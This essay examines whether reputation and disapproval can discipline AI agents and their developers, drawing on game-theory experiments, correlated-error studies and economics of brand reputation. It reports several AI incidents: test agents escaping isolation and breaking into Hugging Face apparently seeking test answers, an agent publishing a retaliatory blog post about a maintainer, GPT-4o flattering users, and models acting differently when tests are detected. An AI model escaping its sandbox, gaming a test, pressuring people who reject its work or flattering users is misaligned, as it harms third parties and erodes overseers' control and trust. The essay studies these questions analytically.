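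A common standard is harder to apply when harm is defined by the user's own values, so that an action counts as distorted if it conflicts with them. If a chatbot writes a break-up message and two people send it word for word, one may be grateful while the other feels that somebody else wrote to her partner. A stranger who reads both conversations can't tell which user the chatbot has harmed.

### Many copies, one mistake

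If a million people ask copies of one AI model the same tax question about home offices, most of them may get the same wrong answer. The copies have the same weights and learnt the same misconceptions, so their answers differ only because of chance in word choice and differences in what users type. Among a million human tax advisers, most would answer correctly, and the rest would be wrong in various ways. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, warn that the mistakes of copied agents may not cancel out in aggregate.

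Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how strongly copies err together. They had copies of a small open model bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The correlation between two copies' errors was about 0.70, where 0 would mean that they erred independently and 1 that they always erred together. For N forecasters with an error correlation of ρ, the number of independent forecasters who would provide as much information is

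N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

With ten copies this comes to about 1.4. As N grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, which is also about 1.4, so a million copies would be worth hardly more than ten. In the experiment, the figure stayed flat from five to forty copies, and the market did no better than a single copy.

Part of the correlation came from a late stage of training that steers a model towards the answers people prefer. In one family of models, this training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. The questions dealt with common misconceptions, which may have made the copies look more alike than they would on other subjects. The models tested had at most 70 billion parameters.

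Asking another company's chatbot helps less than one might hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. Begin and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.40 between different models, which makes ten of them worth about 2.2 independent forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. Among 349 models on a second set of questions, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for guessing. Errors coincided more often between more accurate models.

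Jo (2026) cautions in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any claim of excessive agreement depends on what the researcher counts as independence and on which models and questions she picks. Many people also give the same wrong answer to a trick question, and human advisers read the same textbooks. Neither Begin's experiment nor Kim's leaderboard comparison tested human advisers on the same questions. However, Kim and colleagues cite work on creative tasks in which different models' responses were much more alike than people's.

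Shared errors affect reputation in two opposite ways. They make it harder to catch a mistake by comparing answers, because two friends who get the same wrong answer will each take the other's as confirmation. But once someone catches the mistake, the discovery is relevant to every user, because a fault in one copy of a model is probably present in all of them. A complaint about one tax adviser, by contrast, is of almost no use to the clients of other advisers.

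### What the company can see

The operator can look for bad answers without waiting for users to notice them. Sharma and colleagues' software sorted the 1.5 million conversations, grouped similar ones and wrote summaries that protected users' privacy. It found cases in which the assistant had confirmed a delusion and the user, delighted, would never have complained. In the illustrative example, where users recognise 5% of cases and report 1% of those, this method would not depend on users doing either.

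The method also has limits. A company can't see what happens after a conversation ends, and Sharma and colleagues used one Claude model to judge conversations that came mostly from other Claude models. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates less accurate models, especially those from its own company, because it marks shared mistakes as correct. However, when Sharma and colleagues compared their classifier with human ratings, over 95% of its judgments were within one step of the human's on a four-step scale.

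A model also builds a record far faster than any person. To be 95% confident that an adviser gives harmful answers less than once in 10,000 consultations, one needs to see about 30,000 consecutive consultations without a harmful answer. A human adviser who sees 1,000 clients a year would need 30 years to reach that number. A service with 100 million conversations a day reaches it in about 26 seconds, although someone still has to examine the conversations properly. This speed also makes changes to a system less of a problem, because a new version could have a large record within minutes of its release.

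Corrections can spread to every user as quickly as faults do. On the Sunday night after the GPT-4o update, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version for everyone, which took about 24 hours. Nobody could retrain a million human advisers that quickly. But restoring the old model did not help anyone who had already quit a job with the updated version's encouragement.

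Strangers pooled their evidence in that case too. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread public reports that ChatGPT had become excessively flattering, even towards delusions and destructive ideas. The fault was so common and so easy to recognise that users didn't need to know one another. Claude Code's faults were less consistent and took weeks to sort out. A harmful answer that appears once in 10,000 conversations and pleases the person who receives it is much less likely to become a public scandal.

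The main obstacle may therefore be who holds the information, rather than scale. In the model of the medieval fairs, a judge kept the record and any merchant could pay to consult it. The company behind a chatbot keeps the record of its own product's conduct and decides what to look for in it and how much to publish. It can also misread the evidence, as OpenAI did when it trusted its user trials over its expert testers. Outsiders would need audits or incident reports to check the company's conclusions.

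Sharing the information would let strangers learn from one another's experience without meeting, though it wouldn't settle disagreements about what good advice is or make two copies of a model err independently. It need not expose anyone's private conversations, since Sharma and colleagues published rates and summaries without showing any. But their rates describe Claude.ai during one week, and they may not hold for another company's chatbot or for Claude.ai after its next update.

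## Do people and AI systems respond to each other's reputation and disapproval?

A builder whose neighbours call him a cheat may feel ashamed and lose customers. Reputation and moral pressure depend on such reactions, which may not occur when one party is an AI. People may see no harm in cheating an AI, and the AI may have nothing like shame. Researchers have studied both questions with the donation game and similar games.

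### How people treat an artificial partner

The usual test is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) gave each player 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 37 points and the other got none. In a single round, defecting earns a player more points than cooperating, whatever the other player does.

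People are less willing to cooperate with a machine than with a person, which researchers call the machine penalty. Anwar and Georgalos describe it as clearest in games that people play once, without talking. They summarise a 2021 study by Karpus and colleagues in which people expected an AI to be as cooperative as a human but still cooperated with it less. Distrust can't explain this, but people also felt less guilty about exploiting the AI, which seems a likelier explanation.

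Disclosing that an agent is an AI can make people less willing to cooperate with it. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a human or a bot. The researchers misled some players about which one they were playing with, to separate the bot's skill from people's attitude to bots. The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost this advantage when people learned they were bots. An operator whose agent haggles with strangers would therefore have a reason to hide that it is an AI.

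Anwar and Georgalos got more encouraging results in their own laboratory experiment, in which 234 people played a repeated game, most of them against a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each person played seven games. After each round there was an 80% chance of another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. People who couldn't talk to the chatbot cooperated in 49% of rounds. One conversation before each game raised this to 84%, and a conversation before every round raised it to 85%. Another group played against humans, also talking before every round, and cooperated about 8 percentage points less than the people who talked to the AI. That difference was only marginally significant, and it was indistinguishable from zero in the last three games. People cooperated with the AI at least as much as with a human, but the experiment is weak evidence that they cooperated more.

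These players also had a selfish reason to cooperate, which players of a single round don't have. The chatbot mostly copied its partner's previous move, so someone who defected throughout a five-round game could expect about 37 + 4 × 17 = 105 points, compared with 150 for cooperating throughout. People had to understand how the chatbot played to see this, and talking probably helped. Without conversation, they cooperated only about half the time, even though the chatbot still opened at least nine games in ten by cooperating.

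Some of the behaviour doesn't look purely selfish. Among people who talked every round, the most common strategy against a human was tit for tat, which means copying the partner's last move. About 40% appeared to follow it. Against the AI, about 40% appeared to cooperate unconditionally, compared with 15% against a human. Anwar and Georgalos caution that the two strategies are hard to tell apart when hardly anyone defects. When cooperation broke down, the human almost always defected first.

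The experiment included no human pairs who played in silence, so it can't show whether there was a machine penalty before anyone spoke, only that there was none once people could talk. That finding agrees with a 2018 study by Crandall and colleagues, in which even ready-made messages from a machine roughly doubled mutual cooperation and brought it close to the level of human pairs.

### An AI in a group

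Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, looked for the penalty in groups and didn't find it. Their 236 participants played online in groups of three humans and one simple program, which the researchers labelled as a human in some groups and as an AI in others. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally, so each token contributed returned 0.375 tokens to the player who gave it and 1.5 to the group as a whole.

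Participants' contributions mainly followed what they and their group had given in the previous round. The researchers had predicted that people would give less when one member was an AI, but any effect of the AI label was smaller than 5 tokens out of 100. Nearly a fifth of participants said they had doubted the description of their group, but leaving them out didn't change the result.

However, participants saw only the group's total, not what each member gave. They could hardly tell whether the AI was contributing its share, and they could not punish it alone. Holding back 10 tokens would have reduced the AI's payoff by 3.75 and the other two humans' combined payoff by 7.5. The program's behaviour made little difference either, even though it gave everything in some groups and nothing in others. Mutzner and colleagues suggest that the label might matter again if people could see each member's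 conduct, as a reputation system would allow.

The machine penalty seems to depend on the setting. It is strongest when only people's conscience protects the AI, and it can disappear when the AI can retaliate or when people can't hurt it without hurting other humans. A shop's AI agent is in the weakest position if it deals with each customer once and can't complain to anyone about them.

It is less clear whether an AI's disapproval affects people by itself. Anwar and Georgalos cite research in which a response that made people feel heard did so less once they knew an AI had written it. That research dealt with sympathy, and blame might work differently. None of these experiments gave an AI the cost-free disapproval points that Masclet and colleagues gave their human groups, so they can't separate the effect of the AI's opinion from the effect of its power to retaliate.

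### Language models that gossip

Experiments on AI systems usually replace the human players with language models. Zhu and colleagues had eight models play the donation game. Four were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. When the game had no known end and the players could not gossip, six models never helped anyone. The other two, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, helped 36% and 8% of the time, respectively.

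The researchers then let each recipient publish a message about the donor, in a tone ranging from praise through mockery to harsh criticism. Cooperation rose to between 60% and 100%, depending on the model. In reasoning mode, DeepSeek-V3.1 went from never helping to always helping. The lower figures are uncertain because the researchers ran each setting only five times. Qwen3, for example, averaged 69% with a standard error of 24 points.

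The reasoning models also followed the theory when it called for refusal. If the game had a fixed last round, they mostly stopped helping, even with gossip, while some of the ordinary chat models kept helping even though this left them worse off. When a donor refused to help, the reasoning models usually criticised the donor, whereas the chat models mostly reported the refusal neutrally.

Putting the messages in words seems to have helped. When Zhu and colleagues replaced them with a bare 1 or 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless they also told the models which number was good. Even then, several models did worse than with full messages. A bare label has the same weakness as image scoring.

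In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) also let agents choose their partners. Each agent kept written opinions of the others, passed some of them on, and could cut its links to agents it thought badly of. Cooperation collapsed without this system. When agents had it, the cooperative ones formed lasting clusters and isolated the exploiters. Zhu and colleagues object that the setup included altruistic agents from the start, so it doesn't show that selfish ones would behave this way. The agents also preferred to pass on good news about one another, and when bad news is rarely repeated, cheats have more time before others learn to avoid them.

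### Reputation compared with contracts

A good result with gossip doesn't show that reputation is the best way to keep agents honest. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared reputation with other arrangements by having six models play four games, including a prisoner's dilemma and a common-pot game. On its scoring scale, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

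| Arrangement | What it adds to the game | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing; the models play once | 7% |
| Reputation with longer records | New partners each round, with a record that also covers the partner's past partners | 23% |
| Reputation | New partners each round, with a record of the partner's recent moves | 32% |
| Repetition | The same partner each round | 59% |
| Mediation | A third party that can play on behalf of those who delegate to it | 70% |
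| Contracts | Payments between players that depend on how they play | 80% |

In principle, all of these arrangements except the first can support full cooperation. Contracts have the advantage of changing the payoffs directly. In this study's prisoner's dilemma, each player earned 2 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector earned 3 and the other player nothing. Suppose the players agree that a lone defector must pay the other 2. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0. Cooperating now earns more whatever the other player does, so neither player has to predict the other's choice or know its past. Someone still has to enforce the payment, which the experiment did automatically.

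Under the reputation arrangements, the models nearly always defected against a partner that had just defected, as a reputation system requires. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet, which leaves an agent little reason to earn a good record. The models also cooperated more when another round was less likely, although a reputation should be less valuable when fewer rounds are expected.

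Longer records seemed to make matters worse, even though in theory people need to know whom a partner refused to be able to judge the refusal. The gap between 23% and 32% is well within the margin of error, so it may be due to chance. Tewolde and colleagues point out that people also tend to prefer simpler rules.

It is hard to say why gossip worked so much better for Zhu and colleagues. They reported each model's results separately, while Tewolde and colleagues mixed models in *CoopEval*, including some that were easily exploited or hard to predict. Zhu's agents also read explicit praise and criticism, whereas *CoopEval*'s agents had to draw their own conclusions from lists of moves. A market of agents from many companies would probably be more like *CoopEval*, unless its designers gave agents judgments of past behavior as well as records of it.

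### Good names, bad names and angry faces

In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) assigned each partner a reputation, whereas in both earlier experiments it came from the partner's previous moves. Before 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, they told each model that a questionnaire had shown its partner to be cooperative or competitive, or that nothing was known about the partner. The partner was a script that played a generous strategy in half the games, rewarding cooperation and often forgiving defection, and an extortionate one in the rest, cooperating just often enough to draw the model into being exploited.

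The three reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, cooperated 61.9% of the time with partners of good reputation and 41.5% with partners of bad reputation. The partner's actual conduct mattered far more, with the models cooperating 91.2% of the time with generous partners and 17.7% with extortionate ones. A false reputation therefore did some harm, but most of the harm faded as the models gained experience with the partner. A traveller's agent that deals with a hotel only once would have no chance to correct a false first impression.

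Open-source models were less consistent. Gemma 4 and a Qwen model cooperated little with partners who had bad reputations, even when those partners behaved generously. An honest business that a rival had slandered would struggle to get these models to cooperate.

The study also tested something close to disapproval. After each round, the model saw a picture of its partner's face. In some games a friendly face showed joy when both had cooperated, and in others a hostile face showed joy when the partner had exploited the model. Both faces turned angry when the model exploited the partner. In a third group of games the face stayed blank. Three older models, which didn't reason before answering, cooperated more with the friendly faces (54.6%) than with the hostile ones (43.6%). The faces made no significant overall difference to how often the reasoning models cooperated.

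The reasoning models had evidently understood the pictures, because the faces changed their predictions of what the partner would do next. They seem to have used the expressions as evidence about the partner and then relied on its moves, which were better evidence. When one Claude model exploited a generous partner and saw its displeasure, the model explained that cooperating in the next round would signal remorse. De Melo and colleagues caution that such explanations may not reflect how a model really reached its decision. Even if this explanation is accurate, it describes remorse as a way to restore a profitable partnership.

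### What the models were told to want

These results depend on the goals the researchers set. Zhu and colleagues told each model that it was "a self-interested, far-sighted, rational agent" and that its utility was only its own expected payoff. They argue that this doesn't prescribe cooperation or tell the models to track reputations. But they also told recipients that they could use the public log to judge whether a donor was trustworthy, and told donors that every message about them would stay on record. The models therefore had some strong hints, though they still had to work out that helping would increase their own payoff.

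Tewolde and colleagues likewise told their models to maximise their own points. A model that protects its reputation under that instruction is acting strategically. It would stop as soon as its reputation no longer earned it points, as Zhu's reasoning models did when the game had a known end. A person who returns a lost wallet on an empty street has some other motive, and these two experiments weren't designed to test for such a motive.

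The instructions from de Melo and colleagues left more room for other motives. They gave the models no persona and repeated what human participants had read, including that points would become tickets for a $30 lottery. They also stated that everyone was anonymous. In the last round, a model facing a cooperative partner could take 7 points instead of 5 without the partner being able to retaliate later. GPT-5.2 always defected against generous partners in that round, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated with them. Gemini 3's choice depended on the partner's reputation and, when that reputation was bad, also on the partner's face.

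Reputation can't explain Claude's choice, since nobody would hear about it. The model may have learned in training to repay good treatment, or it may have carried on as before. The instruction matters too. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier version, was told to maximise its own points in Tewolde's single-round games and was one of the models that mostly defected. The comparison is only suggestive because the versions and the games differ, but a similar instruction from an operator might make a model bargain much harder than it would by default.

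### Trained character in place of a conscience

Developers try to give their models a disposition to behave well even when good behaviour brings no benefit. In people, conscience serves this purpose. The nearest equivalent in an AI is its trained character, the tendencies it acquires in training and brings to every conversation.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have. It relies more on values and judgment than on fixed rules, and its standard of honesty excludes even white lies. Claude should also be honest and considerate towards people it isn't working for, such as the seller when it negotiates for a buyer, though it needn't look after their interests. OpenAI's Model Spec puts more weight on whose instructions a model should follow. Its late-2025 version also bars the assistant from pursuing goals of its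 own, including extra revenue for OpenAI, which would rule out the hidden steering that worries Schneier.

The best argument for relying on a model's character is that a model disposed to be honest will be honest even in a private conversation with a user who can't judge its advice, where reputation gives little protection. Developers can also give the same disposition to every copy at once, whereas a village has to raise each child separately.

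The constitution also makes a reputational argument that Claude talks to so many people that it is in an unusually repeated game, so a lie that seems harmless in one conversation could damage trust in all the others. This gives Anthropic a reason to train for honesty. It gives the model a reason to be honest only if training has made the model care about trust, or at least act as if it did.

Neither company wants its models to respond to disapproval the way people do. The constitution says that Claude's sense of security shouldn't depend on approval, and the Model Spec warns against flattering users or changing factual answers to please them. This is sensible, because a chatbot that gives way whenever a user is annoyed will end up telling people what they want to hear. But it means that when a user scolds a chatbot for bad advice, the chatbot should change its answer only if she also gives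 it a reason.

A user's disapproval can reach the model through the developer, who may use ratings in later training. But training on ratings can also make a model's character worse. OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal for an update to GPT-4o, and the updated model flattered users. The company said the ratings had probably weakened the signal that had been holding flattery in check.

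The main objection to relying on character is that outsiders can't see whether a model has it. In their published documents, the companies describe what they are aiming for, and Anthropic concedes in its own that its training methods are imperfect and that Claude may not fit the description in every respect. A model's own account of its values proves little, since training produced that too. People can't see each other's consciences either, but they can watch a neighbour for years and notice what she does when honesty is to her disadvantage.

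A model's good behaviour while it has something to lose is weak evidence that it will behave well afterwards. With generous partners who had good reputations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 both played in a way that best fitted unconditional cooperation. Before the final round, an observer would have had little reason to prefer one to the other, but in that round one always cooperated and the other always defected. Testing models when they have nothing to lose could help, although some models behave differently when they detect a test.

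Even someone who knows a model's default character accurately can't be sure how an agent built on it will behave, because the operator can add instructions that the counterparty never sees. An airline that knows which model a booking agent uses still doesn't know whether someone has told the agent to get the lowest fare by any legal means.

### When agents put pressure on people

AI agents can also use reputation against people. In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain it, rejected the change because the project wanted contributions to come from humans. The agent looked through his past work for material, then published a blog post accusing him by name of prejudice and of guarding his territory. It later posted an apology.

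In a village, someone who spreads a nasty story risks his own reputation, so he has a reason to be careful. Shambaugh had a real name, a career and a public record that the post could damage. The agent had a username, and readers couldn't tell from the post who was running it or whether that person had wanted the attack. Shambaugh also worried that an employer's AI might one day find the post and treat it as true; an apology doesn't remove that risk if the AI finds only the accusation.

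A model can exert this pressure without malice. An agent trying to get its code accepted may treat a public complaint as another way to achieve that, much as Zhu's agents used criticism to deter refusals. But in Zhu's game, each critic had witnessed the refusal, kept the same name throughout and needed other players' help later. Those conditions made the criticism informative, and an agent on the open internet may meet none of them.

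False identities make criticism harder to judge. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in August 2026 on AI agents using false identities. An agent that can pass for several people can make one complaint look like a widespread opinion, and the target can't find out whether any of the complainants ever dealt with him.

Zhu and colleagues tested a small version of this attack. They added two agents that always refused to help, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the attackers, because they compared the gossip with their own experience and stopped helping the pair. The attackers kept the same names throughout, so past experience with them stayed useful. An employer who reads a stranger's blog post about a job applicant usually has no experience with the blogger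 or the applicant to check the post against.

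## Can the developer's reputation stand in for the AI's?

An AI agent loses nothing when people stop dealing with it, but the company behind it loses customers. Car buyers rely on a similar arrangement. Tirole (1993) points out in *A Theory of Collective Reputations* that a buyer doesn't know the names of the worker, foreman and engineer who built her car. She goes by the brand, and the manufacturer can see who did poor work and dismiss them. Tirole calls this delegated exclusion. A developer can do much the same by retraining or withdrawing a bad model. This works even if the model doesn't care about its future, as long as the developer cares enough about its own.

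### How much a good name has to earn

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a company will keep a promise about quality that no court enforces. They assumed that its managers care only about money. Cutting quality brings a quick gain, because customers go on paying the old price until they notice, but it puts later profits at risk. The company therefore keeps quality up if

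chance of discovery × future profit lost ≥ gain from cutting quality.

In Klein and Leffler's own model the chance is 1, because customers tell one another everything and all of them immediately stop buying from a firm that cheats.

Suppose a chatbot subscription costs $15 a month to provide properly and sells for $20. The company could save $3 a month per subscriber by running a cheaper model and skipping some tests. At an interest rate of 1% a month, a lasting profit of $5 a month is worth $5/0.01 = $500 today. If every subscriber would leave on learning of the cut, the company risks $500 per subscriber to gain $3, so a 0.6% chance of discovery each month is enough to deter it. If only one subscriber in ten would leave, the chance has to be 6%.

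The $5 profit is essential because if competition pushed the price down to $15, the company would lose nothing when its subscribers left, and it would take the $3. Klein and Leffler conclude that even perfect communication between customers can't protect quality unless the price is far enough above cost that the company would lose profit when customers left. They credit Adam Smith with an early form of the idea, since he thought goldsmiths earned high wages because customers trusted them with precious metals. If an AI developer sells below cost to win customers, it would lose only the profits it hopes to make later if those customers left.

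*Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983) describes the same extra profit as a return on what a seller spent building its good name. An earlier version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980), shows how the necessary profit grows when customers are slow to notice poor quality or often miss it. If g is the monthly saving from cutting quality, r the interest rate and q the monthly chance of discovery, the company must earn at least rg/q per subscriber. In the example, this gives the following minimum profits.

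| When customers discover the cut | Monthly profit needed per subscriber |
|---|---|
| Always, after one month | $0.03 |
| Always, after one year | $0.38 |
| With a 1% chance each month | $3 |
| With a 0.1% chance each month | $30 |

In the last case the company would have to charge $45 for the subscription, three times what it costs to provide. Few people would pay that much for a promise they can't check. Klein and Leffler explain that customers who expect companies to cheat will pay only for the cheap version, so companies supply only that.

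Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, is more encouraging about products that customers judge imperfectly even after using them. In his model, better companies still end up with more customers, because fewer leave dissatisfied and more arrive on a friend's recommendation. Reputation can therefore reward quality even if no one exposes a cheating company, as long as customers notice some of the difference.

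Law can also make reputation cheaper to maintain. Shapiro shows that a minimum quality standard limits what a company can gain by cheating. If the law ruled out the worst cuts in quality, so that a company could save only $1 a month by cheating, every figure in the table would fall by two thirds. But customers who wanted a cheap, basic product could no longer buy one.

### Why the incentive is weaker for AI developers

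Reputation can discipline a developer only if customers know whose product failed. Klein and Leffler note that when customers can't tell which company made a bad product, the whole industry loses sales. A traveller whose AI agent books a trip to the wrong Naples may know which travel firm offered the agent but not which developer made the underlying model. The travel firm knows the developer and can test several models and switch suppliers, so developers may face more discipline from such firms than from travellers. But neither firms nor travellers can react to the many bad answers that nobody recognises as bad.

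The person harmed may also not be the developer's customer. Concern for its brand gives a company a reason to behave well because dissatisfied customers can stop buying. A shop cheated by someone else's AI agent has no subscription to cancel, so it can only complain publicly and hope that the developer's customers care.

Some customers have few alternatives. The market-research firm Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude together held about 84% of the market for AI assistants in May 2026 (Business Standard, *ChatGPT market share slips below 50% as Gemini, Claude gain ground*). Someone who uses a free app can install another in a minute, but a company that has built its booking system around one model has to rewrite instructions and repeat its tests to switch, and the replacement may well make many of the same mistakes.

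Cutting corners can also gain a developer much more than lower computing costs. If it skips a month of safety tests, it may release a product before its rivals do. Large expected profits give the developer more to protect, but they also make that lead more valuable.

### Rivals who share the blame

In his 1993 paper and the version he published in 1996, Tirole mainly studies what happens when people judge a member of a group partly by what the other members have done. People do this because they see each member's own record imperfectly. They could ignore the group if they saw that record perfectly, but no member would have a reason to behave well if none of it were visible.

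Suppose a customer has a 50% chance of hearing about a dishonest company's past cheating. If 90% of companies in an industry are honest, a company with no known scandals has a probability of 0.9/0.95, or about 95%, of being honest. If only half are honest, that probability falls to 0.5/0.75, or about 67%. A careful company therefore gets less credit for a clean record when its rivals behave badly, and has less reason to keep its record clean.

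In Tirole's model, this can trap a whole group. After a burst of cheating, people distrust newcomers too, because they can't tell them from the culprits. Newcomers then gain so little from honesty that they also cheat, and the distrust continues after the original cheats have gone. A short crackdown doesn't break the cycle. Tirole offers this as an example rather than a general law. Customers in the model can also respond to distrust by handing over a less valuable task in which cheating does less damage, as a wary traveller might let an agent search for flights but not pay for them.

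Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, tested whether one AI's misconduct changes what people think of other AIs. In their first experiment, 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for late work, and its colleagues got the blame. In the other, it installed ordinary software and did its job. Participants then rated how likely the assistant was to do various bad things, and how likely chatbot or human assistants in general were to do them. A second experiment, with 684 people, named the assistant Ezal and asked about all AIs and all humans.

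| Group that participants rated (1–7, higher is worse) | After ordinary conduct | After the immoral act |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

In the first experiment, suspicion spread to both AI and human assistants, with no statistically significant difference between them. In the second, it spread to AIs in general but not to humans in general. Leaving aside variation explained by other factors, the immoral act accounted for about 13% of the variation in the group ratings in the first experiment and 6% in the second. The difference between reactions to AIs and to humans accounted for another 4% in the second, a modest effect. Suspicion of Ezal the AI rose by 2.79 points, and suspicion of all AIs rose by 1.10, about 40% as much.

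The "double standard" is a difference in how far opinions moved. Even after reading about Ezal's sabotage, people thought AIs were less likely than humans to behave badly. They have also known humans all their lives, so one more story about a bad human could hardly change their opinion of humans. Manoli and colleagues measured opinions right after people read a fictional story that named no company, so their results can't show whether a scandal at OpenAI would make anyone cancel a Claude subscription.

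### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents between July 9 and 13. Its investigators think the agents were looking for the answers to their test. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed related to such tests.

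This failure was unusually easy to trace because the victim had the skill to investigate it and a reason to publish what it found. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI announced its agents' role on July 21. OpenAI published a technical report in August and commissioned an independent one. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments and tighter controls on agents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

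It is hard to say how much OpenAI's concern for its reputation shaped this response, since the company also had to prevent another escape and could expect officials to step in. The measures don't seem to have ended the problem. California alleges that on September 20 another agent escaped during training and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI noticed within minutes, according to the complaint, but the training run continued for two more hours.

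Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states seeking answers about the attack (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). A private lawsuit followed in September, and OpenAI called it without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). California sued on November 16. Its demands include a court order, repayment of losses and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

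Some of OpenAI's legal trouble had causes other than the attack. Florida had sued in June over harm to ChatGPT's users (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). By November at least eight states had brought cases about the chatbot (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). These cases concern dangerous advice and harm to children, and they might well have gone ahead if no agent had escaped.

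California alleges that OpenAI told state investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 cases. No court has tested this claim, and most of the 80 may have been minor. If it is correct, customers judging OpenAI by its reputation knew of about a third of the cases at most, and they learned of the rest because the state had legal powers to ask questions.

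It isn't clear whether OpenAI lost any business because of the attack. Sensor Tower's user estimates end in May, two months before the attack. A weak reaction from customers would be unsurprising, because the attack harmed Hugging Face while ChatGPT kept working normally for its subscribers.

Other AI developers also came under scrutiny. OpenAI's spokesperson said that California was singling it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". The state's attorney general had said in September that he was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Days before California sued, the campaign group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, according to the Russian trade outlet Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*.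 They want the companies to suspend further development. If customers come to see loss of control as a problem with AI in general, they have less reason to leave OpenAI for a rival, and its rivals have a reason to support common safety standards.

### Users who left over a military deal

Sensor Tower, which is independent of OpenAI and its competitors, found that more people deleted the ChatGPT app around the time OpenAI made a deal with the US Department of Defense in February 2026. ETV Bharat's *ChatGPT's Market Share Dips Below 50% For First Time* (2026) reports that the deal "triggered" a significant spike in deletions. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* covers the same research but says only that the deal "coincided with" a rise. Neither gives the size of the increase, but the timing makes it likely that some people left in protest.

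The longer-term figures are much less clear. ChatGPT's share of the market fell from 52.8% in December 2025 to 46.4% in May 2026, but it had already fallen by 12.5 percentage points during 2025. If it had kept falling at that rate, it would have reached about 47.6% in May. The deal can't explain the whole drop, and even the 1.2 points beyond the earlier trend could have other causes.

Claude's monthly users rose from 60 million to 245 million over the same five months. Some of the new users may have come from ChatGPT because of the deal. But ChatGPT also gained about 60 million users, many people use more than one assistant, and Sensor Tower credits Claude with a strong reputation for productivity. Sensor Tower attributes Gemini's growth largely to its inclusion in Google's other products, which has little to do with how well Google behaves.

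The deal was public, and users needed no technical skill to form an opinion of it. They also didn't have to agree on a standard, since those who disapproved could leave while others stayed. Their reaction is therefore a good example of customers punishing a company for its conduct, but a poor guide to what they would do about a hidden fault.

### What scrutiny can reach

Large developers have a lot to lose, and they deal with the same customers, operators and governments year after year. Size can even help customers because, as Klein and Leffler observe, their friends and family are more likely to have bought from a large company too and can warn them sooner. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days of a public outcry. California sued even though it had financial reasons to be lenient. The Los Angeles Times reports that the AI industry's growth helped turn the state's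 budget deficit into a surplus, and that about half of the $366 billion in related venture capital it attracted in 2026 was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic.

But in all these cases, the public could see what had gone wrong. Users posted examples of the flattery, newspapers covered the military deal, and Hugging Face published its investigation. A freelancer who overpays her taxes on a chatbot's advice produces no such evidence, so the developer's reputation gives her little protection. It protects her better against faults common or dramatic enough that the public will hear about them.

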